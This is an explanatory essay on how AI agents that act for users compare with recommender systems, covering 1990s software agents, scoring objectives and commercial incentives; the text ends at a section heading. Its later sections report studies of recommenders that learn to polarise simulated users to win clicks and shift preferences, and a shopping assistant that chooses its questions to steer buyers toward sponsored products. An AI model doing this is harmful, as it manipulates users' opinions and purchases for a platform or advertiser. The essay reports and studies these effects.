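# The shift from recommender systems to AI agents that act for their users

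## What recommenders and agents do, and the claim that one is giving way to the other

A recommender system is software that predicts what a person will want or respond to and shows a ranked selection, leaving the choice to the person. Recommender systems produce the rows of films on a streaming service, the suggestions in an online shop and the feed of a social network. An AI agent is software that pursues a stated goal through a series of actions, observing the result of each before taking the next. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Tools let the agent search, open web pages, fill in forms or pay. For about two decades, software helped people find things online mainly by ranking them. Since 2025, several technology companies have released agents that make purchases and bookings, and some researchers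 now hold that agents are replacing recommenders.

### One flight, booked two ways

*Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit version of that view and illustrates it with booking a flight. In the older way, a traveller searches travel websites, adjusts the filters, compares fares across several tabs and chooses a ticket. Ranking software helps, but the traveller performs every step. In the newer way, the traveller gives one instruction, "Book a flight to New York next weekend within my budget", and an agent queries the sites, narrows the options and completes the booking.

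The ranked list in the older version takes five steps to produce and maintain. The system gathers candidates, say 300 itineraries that match the route and the date. It predicts a score for each, typically an estimate of how likely this traveller is to click on it or buy it, given what this traveller and similar ones did before. It sorts the candidates by score. It displays the top of the list. Then it records which fares the traveller opens, buys or scrolls past, and the record feeds the next round of predictions. (A site that merely sorts flights by price skips the prediction, and is not a recommender in this sense.)

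Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, defines the task as a mapping, which in simplified notation is:

$$R = f(u, t, H, C)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $t$ is the time, $H$ is the record of all users' interactions with all items up to that time, and $C$ is the set of items then available that meet any conditions, such as a date or a price limit. $R$ is the resulting ranked list for that user at that moment. The output contains no action, so somebody still has to read the list and act on it.

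A recommender system's weak point is the data it learns from. A click can reflect a passing curiosity or a lasting preference, and click and purchase data don't show which, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Agentic Recommender Systems in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*. The usual safeguard is the user, who judges the recommendations. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an implicit contract in which "recommender systems optimize, and users evaluate".

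An agent chooses its steps as it works towards a goal. It observes what is in front of it (a page, search results, an error message), picks an action, carries it out and observes again. For the New York trip, it might search for Friday evening, find every nonstop flight over budget, try Saturday morning, open a promising fare, discover that a suitcase costs extra, and go back. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent by a cycle in which it observes, reasons about the goal and its constraints, plans if the task needs it, acts, and updates its stored state with what it has found. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) describes an agent that continues until it has met the objective or has no useful action left. A recommender is finished once it has displayed its list, but an agent has to work out whether it is finished,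 and a mistake can leave the traveller without a ticket or with a duplicate.

The two also differ in their action space, the set of things each can do. A conventional recommender can show items. Lin and colleagues list three groups of actions for an agent: talking to the user (asking, confirming, explaining), using tools (retrieving, filtering, browsing the web), and changing something outside the conversation, such as adding an item to a cart or making a reservation. An agent limited to the first two groups can give advice about flights but cannot book one.

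Booking also demands more precision than advising. A list of recommendations can still be useful if its tenth entry is poor, but a reservation is a single choice with a specific date, fare and set of conditions. Andrew Jordan of the travel-technology company Travelport told Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close". Even when the request is to book "within company policy", somebody or something must determine whose policy applies and which restrictions it contains before the airline will confirm. Jordan has a commercial interest in how hard this step looks because his company sells booking software, but the point does not depend on his testimony.

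Plain-language input, by contrast, does not distinguish agents from recommenders. Google's Flight Deals lets travellers describe a trip as they would to a friend. Google's *New ways to plan travel with AI in Search* explains that the tool then shows the best bargains it can find. A language model interprets the request, but the result is a selection of offers from which the traveller picks.

### Who makes the final choice

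The agent in Yang and colleagues' example makes the final choice, "requiring no further user intervention", whereas a traveller given a ranked list still makes that choice, however much the ordering influences it.

A live booking that Travelport, Mastercard and two smaller companies announced on 12 November 2026 fell between these. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), an agent retrieved current offers from an airline, and the traveller checked the flight and fare in a chat and approved that exact booking and price. The payment then went through and the airline issued the ticket. A transaction that differed from the approved one would have stopped at the payment stage, and any later purchase would have needed a new approval. This kind of approval lets the traveller veto a purchase, but how much more choice they have depends on how many offers the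 agent shows. If it shows only one, they can only accept or refuse it. The companies presented the booking as a demonstration and gave no date for a public launch.

Flights are a harder case than the example suggests. Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, began completing hotel bookings in August 2026 but does not complete flight bookings, according to PPC Land's *google ai mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in us rollout*. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reported in November 2026 that United had banned AI agents from booking its flights.

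### The claim and its source

Yang and colleagues describe the change as part of a three-era history of the web. Each era has a dominant way of connecting people with information and services, and a business model that fits it.

| Era | Dominant pattern | What the user does | What companies compete for | What companies measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC web | Search | Types queries and browses by hand | Human clicks | Click-through rate, cost per click |
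| Mobile web | Recommendation | Takes in personalised feeds | Human engagement | Viewing time, conversion to purchases |
| Agentic web | Action | Hands over tasks with many steps | Selection by agents | How often agents call on a service, and how often it succeeds |

In their account, recommendation overtook search when users' own posts, videos and listings became too numerous for keyword queries to sort, and when people moved to phones, where screens are small and sessions short. They say agents are now overtaking recommenders because language models can break a task into steps and operate other software.

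They state the claim most strongly in their discussion of algorithms. They write that earlier recommenders treat each recommendation as an isolated prediction and neglect the rest of the task it belongs to, while agents plan across many steps. They call the change "a fundamental transition from passive recommendation to prescriptive and goal oriented behavior". This contrast is slightly overstated, since some recommenders trained by reinforcement learning already optimise over a sequence of recommendations.

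"Passive" also has two meanings. In the three-era comparison it describes the user, who consumes whatever the feed serves. In the passage on algorithms it describes the software, which only reacts to a person. Huang and colleagues use the word in a third sense, for systems that suggest nothing until they receive a query. Many feeds are not passive in that sense, since they show people material they did not ask for. No recommender can carry a task through to its end, and only that part of the contrast with agents holds.

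The passage on algorithms cites several research systems as evidence. ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates written reasoning with actions, improved results on question answering and interactive decisions. AdaPlanner, which revises its plan as feedback comes in, beat standard baselines on simulated tasks. Plan-and-Act, which uses separate models for planning and execution, led on long web-navigation tests. The passage also cites WebArena and other benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. These are good evidence that by mid-2025 researchers could build software that completes web tasks under test conditions. But the evidence includes no usage data and no trial comparing an agent with a recommender on the same task, so it cannot show that people had begun to move from recommenders to agents.

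Yang and colleagues divide the web's history into three eras, but they note that these are "not strictly distinct" and that technologies and business models from different periods coexist. In their history, recommenders existed on the PC web before phones made them central, and search stayed available after feeds arrived. In their definition of the agentic web, agents work alongside people who still use websites themselves. They also expect somebody to build recommendation engines for agents, with advertising aimed at agents. If that forecast is right, recommendation will continue after the recommendation era, with agents as a new audience.

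### Three claims under one description

That forecast shows how easy it is to confuse three claims: that developers are rebuilding recommenders with agents inside them, that agents are becoming the readers of recommendations, and, most boldly, that agents are replacing recommenders. All three could be true, but evidence for one gives little support to the others.

Most of the academic work on "agentic recommender systems" is about rebuilding recommenders. Huang and colleagues sort them into four levels: fixed algorithms that work from past data, deep-learning systems that personalise in real time, systems that ask users questions to learn more about what they want, and agents that plan and improve themselves. In March 2025 they placed most research at the two middle levels. Lin and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to March 2026, use a finer scale from L0, a passive ranker, to L6, a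 hypothetical society of agents. They also sort systems by what the agent does. Some agents assist a conventional recommender, which still produces the final ranking. Others make the recommendations themselves and use conventional rankers only as tools, if at all. A third group imitates users, producing artificial clicks and ratings that developers can use to train or test a system.

Lin and colleagues call the takeover of recommending "agentic replacement". The term can confuse, because the agent has replaced the ranking algorithm but the customer may still be looking at a list. The survey concedes that many of today's systems "still output ranked items rather than executing end-to-end tasks". Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo describe such a system. A customer asks for a Mickey Mouse-themed birthday party. The system asks about colours and diets, learns that the food must be gluten-free, and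 sends separate agents to look for cakes, decorations and party favours. Another agent checks that the items go together, and the customer then asks for a bigger cake and some balloons. The system does far more than score 300 items once, but the customer still ends up looking over a selection of products.

Lin and colleagues count roughly 30 papers on such systems in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These counts reflect researchers' interest. Platforms running agents inside their live recommenders would be better evidence for the rebuilding claim, as would experiments that give some users the new version and others the old. A small trial by Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo gives some reason for caution about what rebuilding would achieve. Using Amazon data, they had several systems rank products to predict each shopper's next item. On representative samples, no arrangement of multiple agents improved on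 a single call to a language model without some trade-off. The extra agents helped mainly with shoppers whose histories were unusually varied. The trial doesn't show how either approach would compare with a conventional ranker, since both used a language model.

The claim about readers is that the recommender stays, but agents read its output instead of people. Abdollahpouri and colleagues, who work at Spotify, treat this claim as independent of how the recommender works internally. A person scanning a page responds to layout, pictures and other people's ratings, while an agent needs fields it can check against the request, such as price, arrival time and refund terms. Success then depends on whether the chosen item met the user's constraints, and clicks and viewing time are no longer useful measures of it. Sponsored placements also lose some of their value if no human sees the page.

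Sun considers only agents that run on the user's side and act only for the user, not assistants that platforms build for their customers. Sun adds an explicit goal to the recommendation task, such as the longest battery life for under $1,000, and lets the agent send the same goal to several platforms and merge their results. For a single booking, the traveller's agent might collect flights ranked by three travel sites' recommenders and rank them again.

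The natural way to test this claim is to check platforms' logs for what share of recommendation requests comes from agents, whether that share is growing, and whether agents buy from the lists they receive. An interface built for agents is weaker evidence, because a company can build one that hardly any agent uses. Both papers are position papers, and neither includes such figures. Abdollahpouri and colleagues assert that evidence of the shift is already emerging. Sun is more cautious and calls a mixed audience of people and agents a "highly plausible near-future setting".

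Agents would be replacing recommenders if people used agents for decisions they once made from ranked lists, and used recommenders less as a result. Product launches cannot establish this. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Booking.com introduced Lola, an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. The travel service Mindtrip had already put flight search, choice and payment inside a single chat, which Skift's *Mindtrip Launches Sabre’s Agentic Flight Booking With In-Chat Checkout* describes as a live test of whether travellers will book that way. Evidence of replacement would have to show, for the same kind of purchase over the same period, that agents complete a rising share of purchases and that use of the ranked pages where people used to choose is falling.

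A rising share of agent-placed orders, meaning purchases that an agent itself completes, could mislead on its own because these orders may still depend on a recommender. Someone might choose a flight from a ranked list and then tell an agent to buy it, in which case the recommender is used as before and the agent replaces the checkout form. Or the agent might take its shortlist from a travel site's own recommender. The traveller then no longer reads the list, but the recommender is used as much as before, which supports the claim about readers. A count of agent-placed orders cannot separate these cases from bookings in which the agent searched and chose on its own.

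The answer may also differ from one kind of recommender to another. Sun expects music, video and news recommenders to keep addressing people directly, because nobody can delegate listening to a song, whereas the value of a purchase lies mostly in its outcome. Abdollahpouri and colleagues likewise write that the shift does not make recommendation to humans obsolete. Even if agents took over flight booking completely, that would therefore be little evidence that they will replace video feeds.

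## Software agents of the 1990s and why they mostly stayed advisers

Researchers were already predicting in the 1990s that software would act for its users. In 1994 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Laboratory, wrote that the complexity of new online services would require the computer to become "an intelligent, active and personalized collaborator". In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, she expected her e-mail agent to become a product within about two years. Elon University keeps both the passage and the interview in a collection of predictions from the period. In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes predicted a "social revolution" that would give almost anyone the kind of support staff then available only to a privileged few.

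In *Compelling Intelligent User Interfaces* (1996), Birnbaum, Horvitz and colleagues wrote that decades of work on intelligent interfaces had produced less commercial impact than once expected, although they thought this was starting to change.

The agents of the 1990s predated large language models, and most of them learned a user's habits or followed settings the user entered.

### How Maes's agents chose between suggesting and acting

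*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes agents for e-mail and meeting invitations that learn by watching their user. The agent stores each situation together with the action the user took. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992), the record of each invitation includes 32 details about the meeting, any conflicting appointments and the user's schedule that week. When a new invitation arrives, the agent compares it with each stored one, giving more weight to details that have been good guides to the user's past actions. It then predicts an action from what the user did in the five most similar cases.

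It also computes a confidence in the prediction:

$$\text{confidence} = \left(1 - \frac{d_p / n_p}{d_o / n_o}\right) \times \frac{n_p + n_o}{N}$$

Here $d_p$ is the distance to the nearest case in which the user took the predicted action, and $n_p$ is the number of such cases among the $N$ nearest. $d_o$ and $n_o$ are the same quantities for other actions. Cases beyond a maximum distance do not count towards $n_p$ or $n_o$, and a negative result becomes zero. The first factor is high when the cases that support the prediction are closer and more numerous than the cases against it. The second factor lowers the confidence when few remembered cases resemble the new one.

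Suppose a student invites a professor to a meeting on Tuesday afternoon. Kozierok and Maes set $N$ to 5 and the maximum distance to 12. The agent finds that the professor accepted three similar invitations, at distances 4, 5 and 7, and declined one at distance 6. The fifth case lies at distance 14, too far away to count. The agent predicts that the professor will accept, with this confidence:

$$\left(1 - \frac{4/3}{6/1}\right) \times \frac{4}{5} \approx 0.62$$

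The user sets two confidence thresholds that determine what the agent does next. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action it predicts. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it takes the action without asking and records it in a report the user can inspect. If the professor has set these thresholds at 0.5 and 0.9, the agent suggests accepting. By the end of term, the five nearest cases might be four acceptances, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one refusal at distance 6. The confidence would then be about 0.96, and the agent would accept the invitation without asking.

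The agent's confidence measures how well the current situation matches past ones. It does not account for how serious a mistake would be, so users set the thresholds separately for each action, and Maes and Kozierok suggest a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse. Approval prompts in today's agents serve a similar purpose. The method also works only when users do similar things repeatedly, so they could not ask such an agent for a kind of trip it had never seen them book.

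Maes and Kozierok tested seven scheduling agents on several months of simulated meetings. The agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. But the data came from a hypothetical professor, director and six students, whose responses the researchers chose to fit each person's assigned schedule and preferences. Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning. Results from CAP, a comparable calendar agent, suggest that they were right to be cautious. *Interface agents*, Middleton's survey of the field, gives CAP's accuracy as 31 to 60 per cent, with an average of 47, which was not enough for automation.

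### Letizia

Henry Lieberman, also at the Media Laboratory, built an agent called Letizia to help people browse the web. *Autonomous Interface Agents* (Lieberman, 1997) describes how Letizia built a profile from the pages a user chose, looking for words that were common in those pages but rare in general. While the user read a page, Letizia fetched the pages one link away, then those two links away, and so on. It showed the most promising ones in a separate browser window. When the user moved to another page, the search started again from there. In Lieberman's example, a user who often reads about France and about jazz opens a calendar of Boston events, and Letizia might find an announcement of a French jazz festival a couple of links away.

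Letizia had two properties that people tended to confuse under the word "agent", and Lieberman used it to distinguish them. An interface agent can operate the same windows and menus as the user without an explicit command for each change. An autonomous agent keeps running while the user does something else. A help system that watches what someone types and offers corrections is an interface agent but may not be autonomous. A program that sends an e-mail whenever a chosen web page changes is autonomous but is not an interface agent.

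An agent can be autonomous in this sense and still leave the decisions to the user. Letizia ran without instructions, but the user picked every page, which makes it closer to a recommender than to an agent that books flights. Lieberman chose this deliberately. His first design principle was "Suggest rather than act", because a suggestion only has to be better than nothing and the agent will soon get another chance. *Exploring the Web with Reconnaissance Agents* covers Letizia and a related agent, PowerScout, which turned the user's interests into search-engine queries. The paper predicts that such assistants will "soon be as common as search engines", but both of its examples only recommend.

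### BargainFinder and the stores that blocked it

Andersen Consulting launched BargainFinder in June 1995 as an experiment in shopping for CDs. A shopper typed in the name of an album, and the agent filled in the search forms of nine online record stores. It then summarized the prices and shipping details, and the shopper chose where to buy.

Andersen did not ask the stores for permission. According to Bingley in the trade publication *Directions in Desktop Development*, Andersen saw no need to because its agent, BargainFinder, used the same forms as everyone else, and it regarded the stores' reactions as part of the experiment. The stores discovered BargainFinder in their server logs, where it appeared as often as 2,000 times a day. Several blocked it, as some companies now block AI agents. Other stores wrote to Andersen asking to be included, and one changed its interface so that a visit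 needed a single connection and took about a second.

Bingley reports that several stores found the traffic too heavy to handle. They may also have disliked the competition on price. *Agents to the Rescue?* (West, Ariely and colleagues, 1999) cites earlier work suggesting that many retailers hesitated to sell online because they feared easy comparison. *Does Information Undermine Brand?* (Waldfogel and Chen, 2003) followed the online shopping of more than 30,000 households over 13 months in 1998 and 1999, and found that people who started using price-comparison sites shopped about a tenth less at a broad group of branded retailers. That gives large retailers a plausible motive for blocking, but it does not show what the record stores were thinking in 1995.

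### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought agents were the wrong goal. In 1982 he had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can undo it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records his debates with Maes at two conferences.

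Shneiderman's main example was FilmFinder, which displayed about 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong kind until a few titles remained. He also showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases with unexpected lines, which turned out to be groups of people brought in on the same day, in one county, on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

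His deeper argument was that people can be responsible for what they do with a tool only if they can predict what it will do. When they cannot predict it, they switch it off, as he said operators had done with automatic systems in cockpits and nuclear control rooms. He also objected to calling software intelligent or autonomous, because this makes the computer sound responsible for failures that a programmer or operator caused.

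Maes replied that his examples suited trained users and well-organised data. The web was disorganised and constantly changing, so nobody could lay it all out on a screen, and most of its new users had no training. She added that people would rather hand over some tasks however good the interface is. She would not fix her own car, for example, even if the engine had a perfect interface for repairs. She did not mind giving up control over the details to a mechanic if the job was done reasonably well. She agreed that people should be responsible for their agents, but saw nothing special about agents in this respect.

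The mechanic example is a good argument for delegation in general, but a weaker one for the agents Maes was building, because it depends on the mechanic being competent enough to be left alone with the car. Maes said that it would be very hard to make agents that always did the right thing, so she had concentrated on applications where an error would do little harm, such as suggesting a web page. Users also gain the least from not having to check the agent's work in those applications.

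By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes held similar views. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", that learning algorithms could be useful underneath an interface if what the user saw remained predictable. Maes had written in her statement for one of the conferences that direct manipulation "will have to give way" to delegation, but she now called agents a complement to it and said users must be able to bypass them. She imagined a version of FilmFinder that learned a user's taste and highlighted films on the chart. Horvitz later applied the same idea in LookOut, a system for scheduling and managing meetings that combined automation with direct manipulation.

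Maes's version of FilmFinder would have been a recommender, with a learning algorithm beneath a screen of options for the user. Firefly, a site from a company that Maes had co-founded, was already recommending films and music by finding users with similar tastes. Shneiderman had searched the site for agents and found only that the company used to be called Agents, Inc.

### Why advice won

Limited language understanding is the most obvious explanation. Shneiderman pointed out that several commercial products for questioning databases in ordinary English had already disappeared. Letizia counted keywords, and BargainFinder could search for CDs at nine stores. Because the software could not interpret new requests, developers had to specify each task in advance, which ruled out a general assistant.

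Some narrow agents did act for their users, however. Kasbah, another Media Laboratory project, let people create agents to buy and sell second-hand books and CDs. A seller could tell the agent to ask $12 for an album, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of a two-month period before lowering the price. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents. Maes had tested the system with 200 people and was preparing a trial for 15,000 at MIT. Middleton reports that users received it well but wanted more human-like negotiation. His survey also covers Sardine, which tried to buy airline tickets according to a traveller's stated preferences. Users could express what they wanted with a few settings. But Kasbah worked inside a marketplace that its developers had built for agents.

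Elsewhere, agents had to use sites built for people. Developers wrote code for the layout of each store's pages, and a redesign could break it. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, wanted to make its contents easier for computers to process, but Bingley quotes him as saying that there was "very little industry pressure to do it". Fragile code would have harmed purchasing more than advice, because misreading a field at checkout could result in a wrong order, while misreading a price in a list would only be a nuisance. This is an inference from how the agents worked, and the problem Bingley documents for BargainFinder is that stores blocked it.

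Blocking cannot by itself explain why agents mostly stayed advisers either, because stores blocked BargainFinder, an adviser that never bought anything. Blocking also did not end price comparison. In January 1999 the Los Angeles Times (1999) described "shopping bots" that displayed prices from many sites. For a Pokémon cartridge that cost $29.99 at Toys R Us, mySimon, one of these bots, listed 11 other stores.

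Money from sellers helped such services survive. A newspaper column called Cybertalk recommended Price Watch, a comparison site for computer hardware where merchants entered their own prices and paid to be listed. The site therefore didn't need to read prices from the stores' pages, and the stores had a reason to cooperate. Sellers would also pay for a prominent position on pages that people read. West and colleagues mention a controversy over Amazon's decision to put "preferred advertisers" at the top of its recommendation lists. Services that gave advice could thus earn money from human attention. But an agent that made purchases could have charged sellers a commission, so showing that advertising kept most agents in an advisory role would require comparing the two businesses.

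There is better evidence that agents mostly stayed advisers because of the harm their errors could do. Maes and Lieberman both said they chose their applications partly for this reason. MailCat, an e-mail agent, predicted which folder a message belonged in. In Middleton's survey, its accuracy was 60 to 80 per cent when it offered one folder and 80 to 98 per cent when it offered three. It could offer three only if the user made the final choice, so it was more useful as an adviser than as an agent that filed messages by itself.

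Making suggestions did not guarantee success. Open Sesame! offered to automate repetitive tasks, but users followed only 2 of its 129 suggestions. The video chain Blockbuster tested a system that recommended ten films based on past rentals, then withdrew it. West and colleagues point out that the system never asked customers whether they had liked the films, and that several members of a family might share one card.

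Online stores were better placed than independent shopping agents. By 1999, according to West and colleagues, Amazon and Barnes & Noble were recommending books with the technique that Firefly had used. A store's recommender works from the store's own catalogue, so it does not have to interpret other sites' pages or get around their attempts to block it. Customers can ignore a bad suggestion, and if they like a good one, the store makes the sale. An independent shopping agent had only one of these advantages, which was that its mistakes were harmless as long as it only gave advice.

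## Whose goals a recommender and an agent pursue

A recommender can work towards a particular result while leaving the decision to the user. Calling recommenders passive and agents goal-directed therefore wrongly suggests that only agents have goals.

### The goal in the scoring formula

A recommender's goal lies in the score by which it ranks items. Suppose a video platform can show the same user two items:

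| Item | Chance of a click | Minutes watched if clicked | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.10 | 9 | 0.9 |

A comes first if the platform ranks by clicks, and B comes first if it ranks by expected viewing time. The predictions about the user are the same in both cases, so the order depends only on what the platform chooses to rank by.

A platform can also combine the two:

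$$\text{score} = P(\text{click}) + w \times \text{expected minutes}$$

A then scores $0.20 + 0.4w$ and B scores $0.10 + 0.9w$, so B moves ahead once $w$ exceeds 0.2. The platform chooses $w$, and users normally never see it. Whatever the value of $w$, the formula doesn't measure whether the user was glad to have watched, so B could rank first even if it is a nine-minute video that people finish and regret.

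Commercial aims can also shape recommendations after items are scored. In large recommenders, a final step reorders the top items for diversity, fairness, freshness and "business goals" (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Large Language Model Empowered Agents for Recommendation and Search*). According to Sun, shops and booking sites optimise for purchases and revenue, while video, music and news services optimise for clicks and time spent. Neither type of platform can ignore what users want, because people who dislike every suggestion will stop coming back, but the platform decides how much weight to give their satisfaction.

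### Recommenders that plan ahead

The formulas above treat each recommendation separately. With reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions, a recommender can also take later effects into account. Shani, Brafman and Heckerman (2005) argued that recommending is a series of decisions and that the system should optimise the whole series. Training searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to recommend in each situation, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

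$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

An earlier version of *An MDP-Based Recommender System* gives the example of an electronics shop that can suggest either a video recorder, which a customer has a 0.6 chance of buying, or a video camera, which the customer has a 0.5 chance of buying. A system that only predicted purchases would suggest the recorder. To use invented amounts, suppose the shop earns $50 on a recorder and $40 on a camera, and camera buyers later buy accessories that earn it another $30 on average. Suggesting the recorder would then earn the shop 0.6 × $50 = $30 on average, and suggesting the camera would earn it 0.5 × $70 = $35, so a system that maximizes the shop's earnings would suggest the camera.

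Shani and colleagues let the site define the reward, which might be its profit on each sale. They note that their system would do worse than an ordinary predictor in tests on past purchases, because it recommends items "by their expected value to the site". The customer's interests affect the calculation only by making a sale more or less likely.

Chen, Beutel and colleagues brought reinforcement learning to YouTube's recommendations in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). An untrained system would make poor suggestions while it learned, so theirs learned from records of what earlier recommenders had shown. These records are lopsided, because an item that the old system rarely showed had few chances to earn a reward. The correction multiplies the weight of each recorded recommendation by

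$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\beta(a \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of recommending item $a$ in situation $x$, and $\beta$ is the old policy's probability of doing so. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the new policy settled on items in the middle. With it, the new policy found the best one. The researchers also tested the method on live traffic. Developers are still building on it: *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses it to optimise whole sessions.

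Like agents, these recommenders pursue a goal through a sequence of actions and adjust to the user's responses. But the platform gives a recommender one goal for all users, while an agent receives a new goal with each instruction.

### Whether recommenders change what people want

Once a recommender optimises a whole sequence of recommendations, an early one can increase the reward by changing the user. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe how a recommendation could alter the user's opinions in a way that leads to more clicks, which count as reward. To decide whether a system does this, they compare its policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

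Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated users, each of whom received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. One user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Showing this user only left-wing posts would produce about 12 clicks if the user's opinions stayed the same. But the simulated users were programmed to become more partisan when they saw posts from the opposing side. If eight right-wing posts raised the chance of a left-wing click to 70 per cent, for example, those eight would produce an average of 0.8 clicks and the 22 left-wing posts that followed would produce 15.4, or about 16 in all.

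The trained recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying which way the user leaned, and the second quarter showing mostly posts from the opposite side. After that, it showed mostly posts the user agreed with. It did not try to polarise the centrist, whose opinions its posts could not shift. A much simpler method earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten posts and then keeping to the source with the best record. Polarising users was therefore not necessary for good results, but training repeatedly produced this behaviour.

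In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated changes in taste more generally. They compared how users' preferences developed under different recommenders with how they would have developed under random recommendations. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning pushed users towards the same narrow set of preferences, and one that optimised only for the next choice did so less strongly. On the researchers' measure of unwanted change, the reinforcement learning recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the next-choice recommender, which scored 40 per cent worse than one penalised for shifting preferences. In this simulation, giving up long-run optimisation would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

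Both simulations depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based theirs on studies of social media but call their model "greatly simplified". Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for people with those a chronological feed would have shown them. The ranking amplified angry tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can differ on a real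 platform. Like most field audits, it does not show whether the ranking changed anyone's preferences, which would require following the same people over time under different rankings.

### What an instruction leaves out

An agent starts with a goal in the user's own words, but those words leave out most of the user's preferences. A user who asks an agent to book a flight to New York, for example, has not said how early they are willing to get up or how much they would pay to avoid changing planes.

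Sun distinguishes what the person wants, what the agent looks for and what the platform is trying to sell. A person might want a light laptop with a long battery life. The agent turns this into conditions it can check, such as a weight below 1.2 kg and at least 16 hours of battery life. A laptop that weighs 1.25 kg and lasts 22 hours would then fail, although the buyer might have liked it best. A vaguer request gives the agent more room to go wrong. Asked to "buy a reliable laptop for work", it might order the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore the buyer's tastes in weight, looks and brand. (Some misreadings do more harm than an unwanted laptop.)

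Recommenders also know only part of what people want, but users can correct them by skipping an item. An agent that makes the purchase has to get the missing preferences from sources such as past orders, further questions or default settings its maker chose. Sun recommends that agents ask about ambiguities before they act. But answering questions takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save, and many people do not know what they prefer until they see the options.

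An assistant's choice of questions can also favour a seller. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that asks about the feature on which a sponsored product does best. If the sponsored laptop has a long battery life but is heavy, the assistant asks about battery life and never about weight. The shopper answers truthfully, and a separate recommender, which has no information about the sponsorship, uses that answer to choose the sponsored laptop. Someone inspecting the ranking would find nothing wrong. The test used synthetic shoppers, so it shows how the method could work, not that any company uses it.

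### How the makers of agents earn money

The maker of an agent can charge users a subscription, sell advertising, take a commission on purchases or sell its own goods. Advertising has already reached AI assistants. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended ads to the AI summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Companies had earlier called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", according to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026).

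When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on completed sales but that the fee would not influence which products appeared. In January 2026, it said that ads would not affect ChatGPT's answers. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the ads they see. That policy concerns ads, so it does not settle whether an agent from Meta would favour advertisers when it shops.

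Amazon has an interest in protecting its own store. Its Buy for Me agent, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app, and in May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether its profit margins and advertising relationships affect the recommendations.

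Outsiders have difficulty checking whose goals a system pursues. Salvi and colleagues note that a system is hard to audit without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards in 2026.

### Experiments with sponsored products

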